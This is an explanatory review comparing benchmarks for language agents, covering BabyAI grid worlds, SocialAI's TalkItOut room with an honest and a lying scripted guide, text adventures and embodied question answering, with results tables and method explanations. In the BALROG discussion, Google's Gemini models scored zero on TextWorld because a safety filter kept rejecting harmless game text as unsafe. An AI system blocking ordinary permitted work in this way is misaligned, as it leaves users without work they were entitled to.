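# Embodied Social Benchmarks for Language Agents, Compared with Text Adventures and Instruction-Following Tests

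## What is being compared, and the terms it needs

An embodied social benchmark is a standard test in which a program that uses language controls a character in a simulated world, perceives only what that character could perceive from where it stands, and has to interact with other characters to finish its task. Older tests of a similar kind include grid worlds where an agent carries out commands, simulated houses where it looks for the answer to a question, and text adventures, where the whole world is described in writing. Researchers first used these older tests on neural networks trained from scratch on a single task. The newer tests are mostly for large language models, which have already been trained on large amounts of text. People disagree about whether having a body and other characters makes a test harder, partly because they mean different things by "harder".

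### One door, four ways

Take a single small task, finding the right door out of a room.

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) gives its agent commands such as "go to a red door". Any red door counts, and a program checks that the agent reached one. Commands can leave out steps. An agent that has to open a locked door may first need to find the key of the same colour, even if the command doesn't mention it.

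It can also be a question that the agent answers by looking. In *Embodied Question Answering*, Das, Datta and colleagues (2017) put an agent at a random spot in a simulated house and ask it a question such as "What color is the car?" If the question were about the colour of the front door, the agent would walk until the door came into view, stop, and give a one-word answer.

In a text adventure, the player reads about the setting instead of seeing it. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) introduced a generator for games of this type. Its usual example is the 1980 game Zork, which opens in a field beside a white house with a boarded front door. The player reads a description, types "open mailbox", and reads what happened. To get through a door, the player has to work out how from the text and type the right words. *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (Urbanek,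 Fan and colleagues, 2019) added other characters to a similar world, called LIGHT.

The last version is TalkItOut, from *SocialAI* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021). The room has four doors and three strangers, a wizard and two guides. One guide knows the correct door and tells the truth, the other lies, and the wizard knows which guide is honest. In the sample episode, the agent says "How are you?" to the wizard and asks where the exit is, and the wizard tells it to ask John. Jack, the other guide, sends it to the red door, and John sends it to the blue one. The agent goes to the blue door and says "Open sesame".

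In an instruction-following test, the command includes the fact the agent needs. In a household task, the agent has to find the fact somewhere in the house, and in a text adventure, somewhere in the text. In TalkItOut, the agent can get the fact only from another character, and one of the characters will give a false answer.

### Agents, bodies and views

A language agent is a program that reads or produces language while choosing actions in an environment. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for systems that run on large language models, which is now the common usage. The agents in BabyAI and SocialAI, whose networks learned to act from scratch, fit only the broader definition.

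An embodied agent has a position in a simulated or physical space, and its actions change that space and what it perceives next. Researchers disagree about what else the term requires. Das and colleagues reserve "embodied" for settings where perception is local, purely visual and dependent on the agent's own movements, which rules out text adventures. Urbanek and colleagues still call the players of the text adventure LIGHT embodied agents, reasonably, since a LIGHT character occupies a place, carries things and can give them to other characters. But the character has no heading. It gets a description of its location and a list of the objects there, so it never has to turn to see something.

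That missing element is egocentric observation, a view limited to what the agent can perceive from its own position and heading. In BabyAI and SocialAI, the agent sees a patch of seven by seven cells in front of it. In Das and colleagues' houses, it sees the image from a single colour camera.

Partial observability is the broader condition in which the current observation does not reveal the whole state of the world. An egocentric view nearly always causes it, but other things can too. Côté and colleagues give the example of a player who finds a locked blue chest. Whether the player has already passed a blue key matters a great deal, but that information isn't in the room description. Text adventures therefore hide information too, so hidden information alone cannot distinguish first-person worlds from them.

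Grid worlds and text adventures simplify the world in different ways. A grid world is a two-dimensional world of cells in which an agent turns, steps and uses objects. BabyAI uses this simple format for speed. Its simulator produces over 3,000 frames per second on a laptop, which matters when an agent may need millions of attempts. A text adventure is a game that describes its world in words and takes typed words as actions. It leaves out physics, so a player who types "open door" opens the door without turning a knob. Côté and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets them study planning separately from motor control.

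### Other characters

A social peer is another character in the environment with its own view, knowledge or goals. A scripted peer is a social peer that follows fixed rules, with no learning and no human control. The wizard and both guides in TalkItOut are scripted peers.

Kovač and colleagues anticipate the objection that a scripted wizard is just a complicated object. They argue that peers differ from objects because they have internal states, such as intentions, moods and knowledge, and because they offer things that objects cannot. For example, a flat surface lets an agent walk on it, while a peer can give directions. The argument is stronger for people than for scripts, since a scripted guide has no moods and its "intention" to mislead is a line of code. But the agent has no access to the code, so it must still infer something hidden about the guide from what the guide says and does.

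This ability to work out what another agent sees, knows, believes or wants is called theory of mind. It has two forms, and machines are more likely than people to have one without the other. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), which argues that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken, calls the two forms literal and functional. Literal theory of mind is predicting the other agent correctly. Functional theory of mind is using that prediction to act well, which the paper measures by regret. Regret is the reward that the best possible response would have earned minus the reward that the agent earned, summed over the interaction.

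Suppose an opponent at Rock, Paper, Scissors plays Rock 100 times in a row, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. An agent might predict Rock every time after the first few rounds, which is excellent literal theory of mind, and still choose its own moves evenly among the three. Its wins and losses cancel, so it averages zero. Always playing Paper would have scored 100, so the agent's regret is 100 points. A quiz on the opponent's next move would not measure this regret.

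Riemer and colleagues add that an agent can have the ability without explicitly representing another mind. An agent that had simply learned the rule "do what the guide named by the wizard tells you" would therefore pass TalkItOut.

### How an agent comes to act

Agents in these benchmarks get their behaviour by reinforcement, by imitation or by prompting, and some by a mixture.

In reinforcement learning, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set it out, the agent acts and the environment returns a new state together with a number, the reward. The agent then adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, so that actions which led to reward become more likely. Several benchmarks use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, for the adjusting. Its main idea is to limit how far one update can move the policy. Let r be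 the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it, and let A be an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's usual result. PPO maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" holds r inside the band between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, an action that went well earns no further credit for becoming more than 1.2 times as likely in one update. Without some such limit, according to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the updates would be excessively large.

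Imitation learning trains an agent on examples instead of a reward. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict a demonstrator's next action from what the agent perceives. BabyAI includes a hand-written bot that can demonstrate every level. The bot tracks which cells it has seen and uses only information a learner could also have gathered. Das and colleagues combine the two methods by first training agents to imitate shortest paths to the target object, then using reinforcement learning while the agents choose their own moves.

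A pretrained language model can skip both steps. A surrounding program, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, turns each observation into text, passes it to the model, reads the reply as an action, carries it out, and repeats. The instructions can be very short. In *TALES*, a suite of text adventures for testing language models, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tell the model only that it is playing a text-based game, should aim for the highest score, should answer with one short phrase such as "get lamp", and can try "help" when stuck. The model's weights do not change during play, so anything the agent learns about the game has to be in the text that the harness passes to it. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a common refinement, which adds free language to the permitted actions so that the model can write out its thoughts between moves. Sumers and colleagues see common sense as the main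 benefit of using a pretrained model, because the model starts with rough knowledge of what doors and keys are for and needs less trial and error.

### Five questions for any benchmark

The differences between the four doors reduce to five questions, which apply equally well to larger tests.

| | Command | Question | Written story | Room with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the agent perceive? | The cells in front of it and the instruction | A camera image and the question | Descriptions in prose | The cells in front of it and what nearby characters say |
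| What can it do? | Turn, step, handle objects | Move, turn, answer | Type any command, most of which fail | Turn, step, say one of 64 set phrases |
| What is language for? | Receiving the goal | Receiving the goal, giving the answer | Perceiving and acting | Getting information from others |
| Who else is present? | Nobody | Nobody | Often nobody; other characters in LIGHT | A wizard, an honest guide and a liar |
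| What is scored? | Carrying out the command | The answer | Points, in most games | Leaving by the right door |

The third question is easy to overlook because all these tests use language in some way. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021) observe in *SocialAI 0.1*, an earlier paper on the same room, that the agent can sometimes get what it needs by asking and sometimes by looking, and has to decide which. A BabyAI agent doesn't have that choice because it cannot speak.

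Many benchmarks report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task within the step limit. TalkItOut gives an agent 100 steps and no credit for partial progress. Cui and colleagues also stop their agents at 100 steps in the main tests, but they count the points that a game awards along the way, so their percentages measure something different from a success rate.

*SocialCoAct* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots, sorts earlier benchmarks by similar criteria: whether the view is egocentric, which senses the data cover, whether the test targets social interaction, whether the model must choose a bodily response, and whether gestures line up with the accompanying words. None of these criteria covers what the other party knows that the agent does not, which is the whole difficulty in TalkItOut.

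### "Arguably harder and richer"

The claim at issue is half a sentence in the related-work section of *SocialAI*. Kovač and colleagues contrast their benchmark with LIGHT and its "virtual embodiment", and write that SocialAI instead tackles "the arguably harder and richer setting of egocentric embodiment among embodied social peers". The claim reflects their view that text worlds neglect the body's role in learning language. They were right to include "arguably", because they ran no agent in a text world for comparison.

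The phrase "embodied social" combines two properties that need separating, a body with a first-person view and the presence of other characters. LIGHT has other characters but no first-person view. SocialAI has both, but it allows much less language than LIGHT, because LIGHT's characters converse freely and SocialAI's agent fills in templates. BabyAI has the first-person view and uses the same grid software as SocialAI, but it has no other characters.

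"Harder" could mean harder to learn from scratch, measured by how much experience an untrained network needs or how far it gets on a fixed amount. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues use the first measure, estimating how much data a general-purpose model needs to perform almost perfectly. In this sense, it is far from obvious that text worlds are easier. The TalkItOut agent picks one of seven physical actions or none, and one of 64 phrases or silence, which makes 520 combinations per step. A text game that accepts commands of up to four words from a vocabulary of a thousand allows about a trillion, nearly all of them useless. The frequency of rewards, however, suggests that text games are easier to learn. Côté and colleagues estimate that most text games give a reward once every ten to twenty steps of perfect play, while TalkItOut gives none until the agent is out of the room.

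"Harder" could also mean harder for a pretrained model that gets instructions and no practice, and the order of difficulty may well change in that case. To an untrained network, saying "How are you?" before asking for directions is an arbitrary rule that it must discover by chance, whereas a language model has met the custom many times. A small network can easily learn by practice to walk three cells forward and turn left, but a language model has to do it from a written or pictured version of a grid, which it may misread. Cui and colleagues prefer text games for this reason, because a model is less likely to fail by misunderstanding the interface when the interface is ordinary language.

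The last, related sense of difficulty is harder to measure cleanly. A benchmark can be difficult because nobody can tell what caused a low score. Das and colleagues note that an agent that miscounts the rooms with chairs in them may have misunderstood the question, failed to recognise a chair, taken a wrong turn, or been unable to count. In TalkItOut, an agent might fail to see the wizard, fail to walk up to him, forget the greeting, or believe the liar, and only the last of these concerns theory of mind. Success is ambiguous too, because an agent that ignores all three characters and says "Open sesame" at a random door will get out a quarter of the time.

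## BabyAI: following instructions alone in a grid world

A low score in BabyAI has fewer possible causes than a low score in TalkItOut, because BabyAI has no liars, no greetings and nobody to ask. This makes BabyAI a useful baseline for the benchmarks that add other characters. Some of these, including SocialAI and the later SocialGrid, run on the same grid software.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues hoped that people would one day train machines by giving them instructions and showing them what to do. They built BabyAI to measure how many lessons this would take. Because they expected the number to be far too large for a human teacher, they used a program as the teacher instead.

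### The world and its language

The grid software, MiniGrid, builds a square world of cells. Each cell is empty or holds one object, which can be a wall, door, key, ball, box or goal square in one of six colours. The agent faces north, south, east or west and has seven actions: turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door directly ahead) and done. It sees a seven-by-seven patch that includes its own cell, and walls and closed doors block the view. The agent receives each of the 49 cells as three whole numbers instead of a picture: one for the type of object, one for the colour, and one for whether a door is open, closed or locked. A full observation is 147 numbers and a command.

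BabyAI's commands come from a small grammar called Baby Language, a fragment of English with about thirty words. In the instruction "put the red ball next to a box after you open the blue door and go to a key", "after you" separates one clause on the left from two on the right, which are joined by "and". Each clause has a verb and one or two descriptions of objects. A description has an article, an optional colour, a type of object and an optional location such as "behind you". "A box" has no colour or location, so any box will do. The agent must open the blue door and go to a key, in either order, and then put the ball next to a box. It has to learn that "after" reverses the order of the tasks in the sentence and "then" doesn't.

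The grammar defines both the wording and the meaning of every instruction, so a program, which Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call the verifier, can check whether the agent followed it without human judgement. The agent still has to work out unstated steps, such as fetching a key.

The grammar allows 2.48 × 10^19 instructions, and the figure is easy to rebuild. Two articles, seven colour options (six colours or none) and five location options (four or none) make 70 descriptions for each of the four types of object, or 280 in all, of which 70 are doors. The possible clauses are then:

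- go to anything: 280
- pick up anything except a door: 210
- open a door: 70
- put anything except a door next to anything: 210 × 280 = 58,800

That makes 59,360 clauses. A clause can stand alone or be joined to another by "and", which gives 59,360 + 59,360², or about 3.52 billion combinations. Each combination can stand alone or be joined to another by "then" or "after you", which gives about 2 × (3.52 billion)², or 2.48 × 10^19.

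BabyAI's possible instructions are less varied than their number suggests. "Put" clauses make up 99% of all clauses, so about 96% of the possible instructions are four "put" commands in a row, and many of these differ only in "a" and "the". There are still too many instructions for an agent to pass by memorising them.

### Nineteen levels and a mechanical teacher

BabyAI has 19 levels, each of which generates random missions. A mission is a starting layout with an instruction. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues defined thirteen competencies, such as crossing a room, ignoring irrelevant objects, moving things out of the way and understanding "pick up", and chose which of them each level would require.

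In the easiest level, GoToObj, the room contains one object, so an agent can succeed without reading the instruction. GoToLocal adds other objects to the room, so the agent has to read the instruction. Larger levels take place in a three-by-three maze of rooms. Only two levels, GoToImpUnlock and BossLevel, have locked doors that the instruction doesn't mention, and BossLevel requires all thirteen of the benchmark's competencies.

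A hand-written bot replaces the human teacher. It keeps a stack, a to-do list in which the newest item comes first. If the bot has to go to a ball it hasn't seen yet, it puts "explore" on top of the list. If exploring brings it to a locked door, it puts "find the key" on top of that, which may require more exploring. When it finishes an item, it removes it and returns to the one below. The bot receives each instruction already parsed, so unlike its pupil, it never has to learn what the words mean. This large advantage is fair, since a human teacher would understand the instruction too. The bot can also give advice from any position, so it can provide extra lessons where the pupil fails.

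### What the first networks needed

In the main 2018 experiment, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained a neural network on each level by imitation, with a million of the bot's demonstrations, and tested it on 512 missions. Two years later Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020), in *BabyAI 1.1*, repeated the exercise with an improved network. These are six of the levels:

| Level | What the agent has to do | Average steps in a demonstration | Success, 2018 | Success, 2020 |
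|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | Go to the named object in one room | 5 | 99.8% | 100% |
| PutNext | Put objects side by side in a maze | 90 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| GoToSeq | Carry out "go to" commands in sequence | 73 | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| SynthSeq | Carry out mixed commands in sequence | 82 | 87.7% | 93.9% |
| GoToImpUnlock | Get through a locked door that the command doesn't mention | 110 | 87.2% | 84.0% |
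| BossLevel | All of the above | 84 | 77.0% | 90.4% |

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues remark that levels with longer demonstrations tend to be harder. Demonstration length is only part of the explanation, because PutNext has longer demonstrations than BossLevel and the 2018 network nearly always succeeded at PutNext. The four levels on which that network fell below 97% are the four that involve sequences of commands or locked doors that the instructions don't mention. The network had less trouble with long walks than with long instructions and missing information.

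The BabyAI paper also measures how much training a level requires, counting a level as solved at 99% success. For GoToLocal, imitation learning took between 148,000 and 193,000 demonstrations, averaging only five steps each. At one demonstration every ten seconds, a person would need over 400 hours to provide even the lower number.

Reinforcement learning needed more data. The agent earned nothing unless it completed the mission, and then its reward was 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n is the number of steps it took and n_max is the most that the mission allowed. An agent that finishes in 16 of 64 allowed steps gets 1 − 0.9 × 16/64 = 0.775, and one that uses all 64 gets 0.1. The success rate counts both as successes. With this reward, GoToLocal, in which the agent walks to a named object, took between 903,000 and 1,114,000 episodes. van Duijn and colleagues tell their students that a simple reinforcement-learning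 algorithm could easily solve BabyAI, which is true for levels like this one if about a million attempts counts as easy.

Better teaching somewhat reduced the number of demonstrations needed. When the bot gave new demonstrations only for missions that the pupil had failed, GoToLocal took 93,000 to 107,000. Demonstrations from a network that had already learned the level worked better still, at 74,000 to 82,000, probably because teacher and pupil had the same design. GoTo, the maze version of the task, needed 341,000 to 409,000 demonstrations from scratch and about half as many after training on GoToLocal. Training first on GoToObjMaze, which teaches an agent to get around the maze but no language, raised the number to between 444,000 and 602,000. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that teaching by a real person would need methods at least a thousand times more efficient.

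Hui and colleagues made some progress with three small changes to the network. They removed a step that blurred neighbouring cells together, added connections that let information skip a layer, and replaced the raw code numbers for objects and colours with learned representations, so that the network no longer had to treat "key" and "ball" as larger and smaller quantities. Success on BossLevel rose from 77% to 90.4%. On the level that teaches "put next to" in a single room, the first two changes alone cut reinforcement learning from about 3 million episodes to 1 million. Hui and colleagues report gains on all levels, but success fell from 87.2% to 84.0% on GoToImpUnlock, where the agent has to work out what its instructor left unsaid. That drop may be chance, since each level had only one training run, but the result is not evidence of progress on that level.

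### The same grid for language models

A pretrained language model already knows what "after" means, so the question becomes whether it can act on what it knows, rather than how much training it needs. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests this with six existing games: BabyAI; TextWorld, a text-adventure generator; Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft; Baba Is AI, where the player pushes words around to rewrite the rules; and two dungeon games, MiniHack and NetHack. The games range in difficulty from BabyAI, which people learn in seconds, to NetHack, which takes them years.

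The method is the same for every game. A harness describes the game to the model in text, with the rules and a list of permitted actions. If the reply isn't a valid action, the harness reports the error and makes a default move. The model gets no examples or practice, and its prompt includes the last 16 observations.

For BabyAI, the harness describes the agent's view in phrases such as "a blue box 3 steps right", so the model doesn't have to recognise the box or count the cells. It does have to remember what it saw before turning, because the directions are relative to the agent's heading. Paglieri and colleagues used five kinds of BabyAI task, with 25 random versions of each, and scored every episode as 0 or 100.

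OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, at 77.6%, followed by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 73.2% and Llama 3.2 90B at 72%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth with 68%, and the smallest Llama scored 8%. The models had particular trouble placing one object next to another, which the 2018 network did almost perfectly. However, the language models needed no demonstrations, while the network needed a million.

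The models did worse on TextWorld. Its three games were a treasure hunt through 20 rooms, a cooking task in 13 rooms with up to five ingredients, and a search for a coin among 40 rooms. The score counts partial progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 42.1% and GPT-4o 39.3%, a gap well inside the margin of error. (Paglieri and colleagues say in their commentary that GPT-4o did better, but their overall averages are only consistent with Claude ahead.) Google's Gemini models scored zero because Google's filter kept rejecting the game text as unsafe.

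The coin search was the hardest of the three, and GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts. Models wandered back into rooms they had already searched. Paglieri and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to explore systematically, but the set-up probably contributed. The shortest route to the coin takes 20 steps, and a model whose prompt keeps only the last 16 observations has no record of a room it left 17 steps ago.

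In NetHack, models that correctly answered in a separate conversation that rotten food can kill the player still ate it and died. Paglieri and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. It resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, except that the knowledge is about food rather than another player. A model may therefore fail a social test for reasons unrelated to other people.

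### Why pictures lowered the scores

Paglieri and colleagues also ran the games with an image of the current state added to the text. BabyAI began as a visual world of sorts, so a picture might be expected to help. For most models it did the opposite:

| Model | BabyAI, text only | BabyAI, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0% | 82.0% |
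| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.0% | 43.2% |

The models still had the text, so they lost no information and would have kept their scores if they had ignored the images. The images must have interfered with how the models used the text.

Paglieri and colleagues suggest several reasons. Such models learn mostly from ordinary captioned photographs, which look nothing like a coloured grid, and they are trained more to describe images than to choose actions from them. The models also saw only the current image, with the rest of the history in words. Paglieri and colleagues tested only the first of these explanations, the grid's unfamiliar look, and they did so in the game Crafter. They redrew the game in three dimensions with Minecraft's graphics, which are common online, and six of the seven models scored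 lower than before. Unfamiliar graphics are therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the exception, scoring 14 points higher with images, although the commentary on BabyAI says that every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse. Paglieri and colleagues attribute its strength with images partly to training on computer use, which involves looking at a screen and deciding what to click. That's plausible, and it would mean that the weakness with images came from training and could disappear with more of the right kind. But the gain is uncertain, because the two scores have standard errors of 6.6 and 5.4 points. The drops for GPT-4o and the smaller Llama are much harder to attribute to chance.

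Scores for single games are better for comparing the two formats than the averages, which are misleading because the image average leaves out TextWorld, a game without pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average seems to improve from 21.0% to 25.8% with images, but nearly all of that gain comes from dropping TextWorld, where it had scored zero because of the filter.

### Scores since then

Paglieri and colleagues keep a public leaderboard that is open to new models and prompting methods, and they mark the entries they have reproduced. It ranks models by average progress across the games, so it is a poor guide to performance on BabyAI. A model that solved every BabyAI task and failed everything else would score under 17%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes the figures on its *BALROG* page from the same leaderboard, so they don't provide independent confirmation of the results.

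Models have scored higher on an easier version of BabyAI than the one in BALROG, and that version is close to solved. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters reached 96.7% on it after reinforcement learning, against 94.4% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 86.7% for GPT-4o. *PriorZero* (2026) uses the same version and explains that the agent gets a list of objects with their positions and can choose an action such as "go to red ball 1". One such action replaces all the turning and stepping that BALROG requires, but the agent still has to understand the command, search, and pick the right object. The trained model in *AgentGym-RL* scored 100% on three kinds of task, including plain "go to" commands, and 80% on two others, one of which was about finding an object.

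With the single steps left in, memory seems to be a large part of the difficulty. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave three language models, the strongest of them Claude Sonnet 4.6, access to a hand-written tracker. In BabyAI, a model could ask it where an object was or request a map of the grid so far. The tracker improved the models' decisions in their tests, which also covered two text games. The 2018 bot had kept a similar record, listing the cells it had seen. Kumar and colleagues say that writing a tracker for each game isn't a practical solution, but it helps show whether a model has forgotten where the key was or doesn't know what to do with it.

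The lowest recent scores come from models that choose actions without reasoning. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that writes no text and only picks from a list of options. Jev completed 21% of BabyAI missions and 42% of 90 TextWorld games, and often repeated actions that had just had no effect. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model also tested without reasoning, completed 51.1% of the TextWorld games and did badly on BabyAI too.

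These results reverse the order found in BALROG, where GPT-4o scored twice as high on BabyAI as on TextWorld. The two studies used different games and scored them differently, so the reversal proves little about either world, but it does show how much the settings matter. TextWorld can generate a game of almost any size, and a model that picks from a list never has to find the one useful command among a trillion. Any claim that grid worlds are harder or easier than text adventures needs to specify the size of the game, the form of the actions and whether the model may reason first. None of these scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show the limits of what language models can do in either world.

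### One command, then obedience

In all these versions, as in the original BabyAI, the agent has no action for speaking. It can't ask where the key is, or which box the speaker meant when an instruction could refer to three. It doesn't need to ask about the box, because the verifier accepts any of the three, though a person who asked for "a box" might well want a particular one.

The grid contains no other agent with its own perspective or goals, only doors, keys, balls and boxes. The bot can interpret instructions and find the key, but it operates outside the grid and supplies completed demonstrations. Instructions are always sincere, and the generator produces only missions that can be completed, so the agent never has a reason to doubt an instruction.

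A pragmatic frame is a regular pattern of interaction that both sides have to recognise, such as "watch me, now you try". BabyAI has only one, in which the agent is given a command and has to carry it out, so the agent can take the frame for granted. A child learning from an adult has to notice whether the adult is giving an order, asking a question, playing a game or showing how something works. An agent could finish GoToImpUnlock, the level on which the improved network did no better, much faster if someone in the maze had seen the key, but only if the agent knew to ask and could tell whether to believe the answer.

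## Embodied question answering: finding an answer by looking around a house

A BabyAI agent carries out an order. In embodied question answering, the agent has to move around a furnished house to find the answer to a question, and it sees camera images instead of a coded grid. As in BabyAI, nobody else is in the simulated world to help or mislead it.

In the task that Das and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent has to answer a question, such as what colour a car is, using only its camera images. It has no map and no reading of its own position. A forward step covers at most 25 centimetres and a turn covers 9 degrees, so a full turn takes 40 actions. The agent has to learn that cars are usually in garages, and that the way to a garage is probably through an outside door. When it has seen enough, it stops and picks one of 172 possible answers.

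The houses come from SUNCG, a collection of more than 45,000 indoor scenes that people made with an online interior-design tool. Das and colleagues kept only homes that all three annotators judged realistic and that had at least a kitchen, living room, dining room and bedroom. These homes have about eight rooms each.

### Questions written by programs

SUNCG labels the rooms and objects, so a short program can write a question about a house and read off the answer. One such program has three steps:

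select(objects) → unique(objects) → query(location)

Suppose a house has one piano and two air conditioners. The first step lists all the objects. The second drops the air conditioners, because a question about "the air conditioner" could have two right answers. The third step produces the question "What room is the piano located in?"

Das and colleagues defined nine types of question:

- which room an object is in
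- what colour an object is
- what colour an object in a named room is
- what is on, above, below or next to an object
- whether a room contains an object
- whether a room contains two particular objects
- how many of an object a room contains
- how many rooms of one kind the house has
- whether one object is closer to a second than to a third

The first dataset, EQA v1, used only the first four question types. Each concerns a single object, so a program can compute the shortest path to it and use that path as a demonstration. Counting the bedrooms has no such path, because the agent must search the house and remember what was there. Using only these four types made training easier, but it left out the questions that need the most exploring.

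Das and colleagues also tried to remove questions that an agent could answer from habit. For each question they looked at how the answers varied from house to house and computed

normalised entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n,

where p₁ to pₙ are the shares of houses in which each of the n answers is correct. The result is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if all the answers are equally common. They dropped questions that scored below 0.5, such as where the refrigerator is, and questions that applied to fewer than four houses. The threshold is lenient. On the usual definition, a question with two possible answers, one of them correct in 88% of houses, scores 0.53 and stays in.

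### A planner, a controller and two rounds of training

The agent navigates using a planner and a controller. The planner chooses to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The controller then uses each new image to decide whether to repeat that action, up to five times, or return control to the planner. The planner therefore makes fewer decisions on a long walk, which makes it easier to learn which of them were good. Once the agent stops, an answering module takes the last five images, gives more weight to those that match the question, and picks an answer.

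The two parts process the question separately because each depends on different words. In "What color is the chair in the kitchen?", "kitchen" matters for walking and "color" matters for answering.

The navigator first learned by imitating the shortest path to the object, starting ten steps away and then ten steps further back in each round. The answering module learned from the images along the same paths. The two worked badly together because the navigator strayed from the shortest path, so the answering module received views unlike those it had learned from. Das and colleagues therefore froze the answering module and improved the navigator by reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each metre of progress towards the object earned 0.005.

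They tested agents in houses that they had kept out of training, starting 10, 30 or 50 actions from the object. People also steered the agent remotely on some of the test questions. These are the results from the first version of the paper:

| | 10 actions away | 30 actions away | 50 actions away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres closer at the end, imitation only | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Metres closer, after reinforcement learning | −1.05 | −0.52 | 0.01 |
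| Metres closer, people steering | 0.44 | 1.62 | 2.85 |
| Entered the object's room, imitation only | 60% | 56% | 46% |
| Entered the room, after reinforcement learning | 65% | 62% | 52% |
| Entered the room, people steering | 87% | 89% | 89% |
| Average rank of the correct answer, imitation only | 3.09 | 3.13 | 3.25 |
| Average rank, after reinforcement learning | 3.13 | 2.99 | 3.22 |

The rank is the position of the correct answer in the agent's ordering of all 172 answers, so a rank of 1 is perfect. After reinforcement learning, the agent explored more and reached the right room more often, but it tended to walk past the object and stopped on its own in at most about a third of episodes.

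When the answering module received the images from a perfect shortest path, the average rank was 3.21, worse than several agents managed by wandering. Das and colleagues attribute this to the shortest path to an object sometimes ending at a poor angle for seeing it. Alternatively, the answering module may have made little use of the images.

### Answering without looking

Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) tested that possibility in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*. They trained a model that received only the question. It averaged the vectors for the question's words and passed the result to a linear classifier. By then EQA v1 had grown to 8,985 questions, and researchers were reporting the share of correct answers instead of the rank.

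Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, compared the blind model with the published agents and a simpler agent of their own. Neural Modular Control, a successor to the planner and controller, breaks the walk into sub-goals.

| | Correct, 10 actions away | 30 away | 50 away | Metres closer, from 50 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no view | 50.34% | 50.34% | 50.34% | −0.44 |
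| Planner and controller, after reinforcement learning | 50.21% | 42.26% | 40.76% | 1.51 |
| Neural Modular Control, after reinforcement learning | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% | 1.70 |
| Simple agent of Wu and colleagues | 52.91% | 48.01% | 47.29% | 2.36 |
| The same agent after practice in the test house | 52.23% | 48.91% | 48.83% | 3.39 |

The blind model doesn't move, so its score doesn't change with starting distance. It beat every agent that started 30 or 50 actions away. Those agents also had the question, so the images made their answers worse, much as pictures lowered most language models' scores on BabyAI.

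Two features of the dataset explain the blind model's success. Only 6 of the 933 test questions were missing from the training set, so a model could learn the usual answer to each question and repeat it. Anand and colleagues tested this by looking up the same or most similar training question and giving its most common answer, which scored 48.45%. The answers were also unbalanced, with brown, grey and black making up about 59% of them. Always giving the single most common answer scored only 17.15%, so the blind model had also learned which colour or room usually goes with which object. It scored 9.09% on the rare questions about what is next to or on top of something.

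The most damaging result for EQA v1 is that even images from the ideal path added little to accuracy. Anand and colleagues gave answering models the last five images from that path, and the best model scored 56.5%, about six points above the score for answering without seeing the house. They add that the ideal path doesn't always end at a good viewpoint, which may account for some of the shortfall.

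### What the replies settle

Wu and colleagues accept this finding and conclude that agents shouldn't be scored on answers alone. They propose giving equal weight to how much closer the agent gets to the object, a measure on which the blind model does no better than chance. Their agent, a simple recurrent network trained to navigate and answer questions jointly without reinforcement learning, moved further towards the object than the more elaborate models did from every starting distance.

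In an easier setting, a user puts a few unfamiliar objects, such as a mailbox or a tripod, in the new house before the test and asks the agent about their colours. The agent gets to know the house by training on paths to these objects. With this training, its progress from the furthest starting point rose from 2.36 to 3.39 metres, still less than a third of the average 11 metres to the target object.

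Scoring navigation exposes a model that never moves, but it doesn't show that an agent got its answer by looking. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the planner-and-controller agent answers correctly while far from the object. An agent could also walk up to a chair and say "brown" only because chairs are usually brown. It is better to write questions that can't be answered without looking, and to check each dataset with a blind model.

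Such blind tests are now common. *ScoutVLA* (2026), which puts the task on a drone, includes a blind model among its baselines. *Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a blind test to screen questions as software generates them. Without this test, the share of valid questions for one drone benchmark fell from 93.7% to 73.5%.

*CityEQA* (2025), which is set in city streets, also provides evidence that movement helps when the questions require it. People who could move around did better than people who had one still image. A single image may not clearly show, for example, the colour of the car next to the red car.

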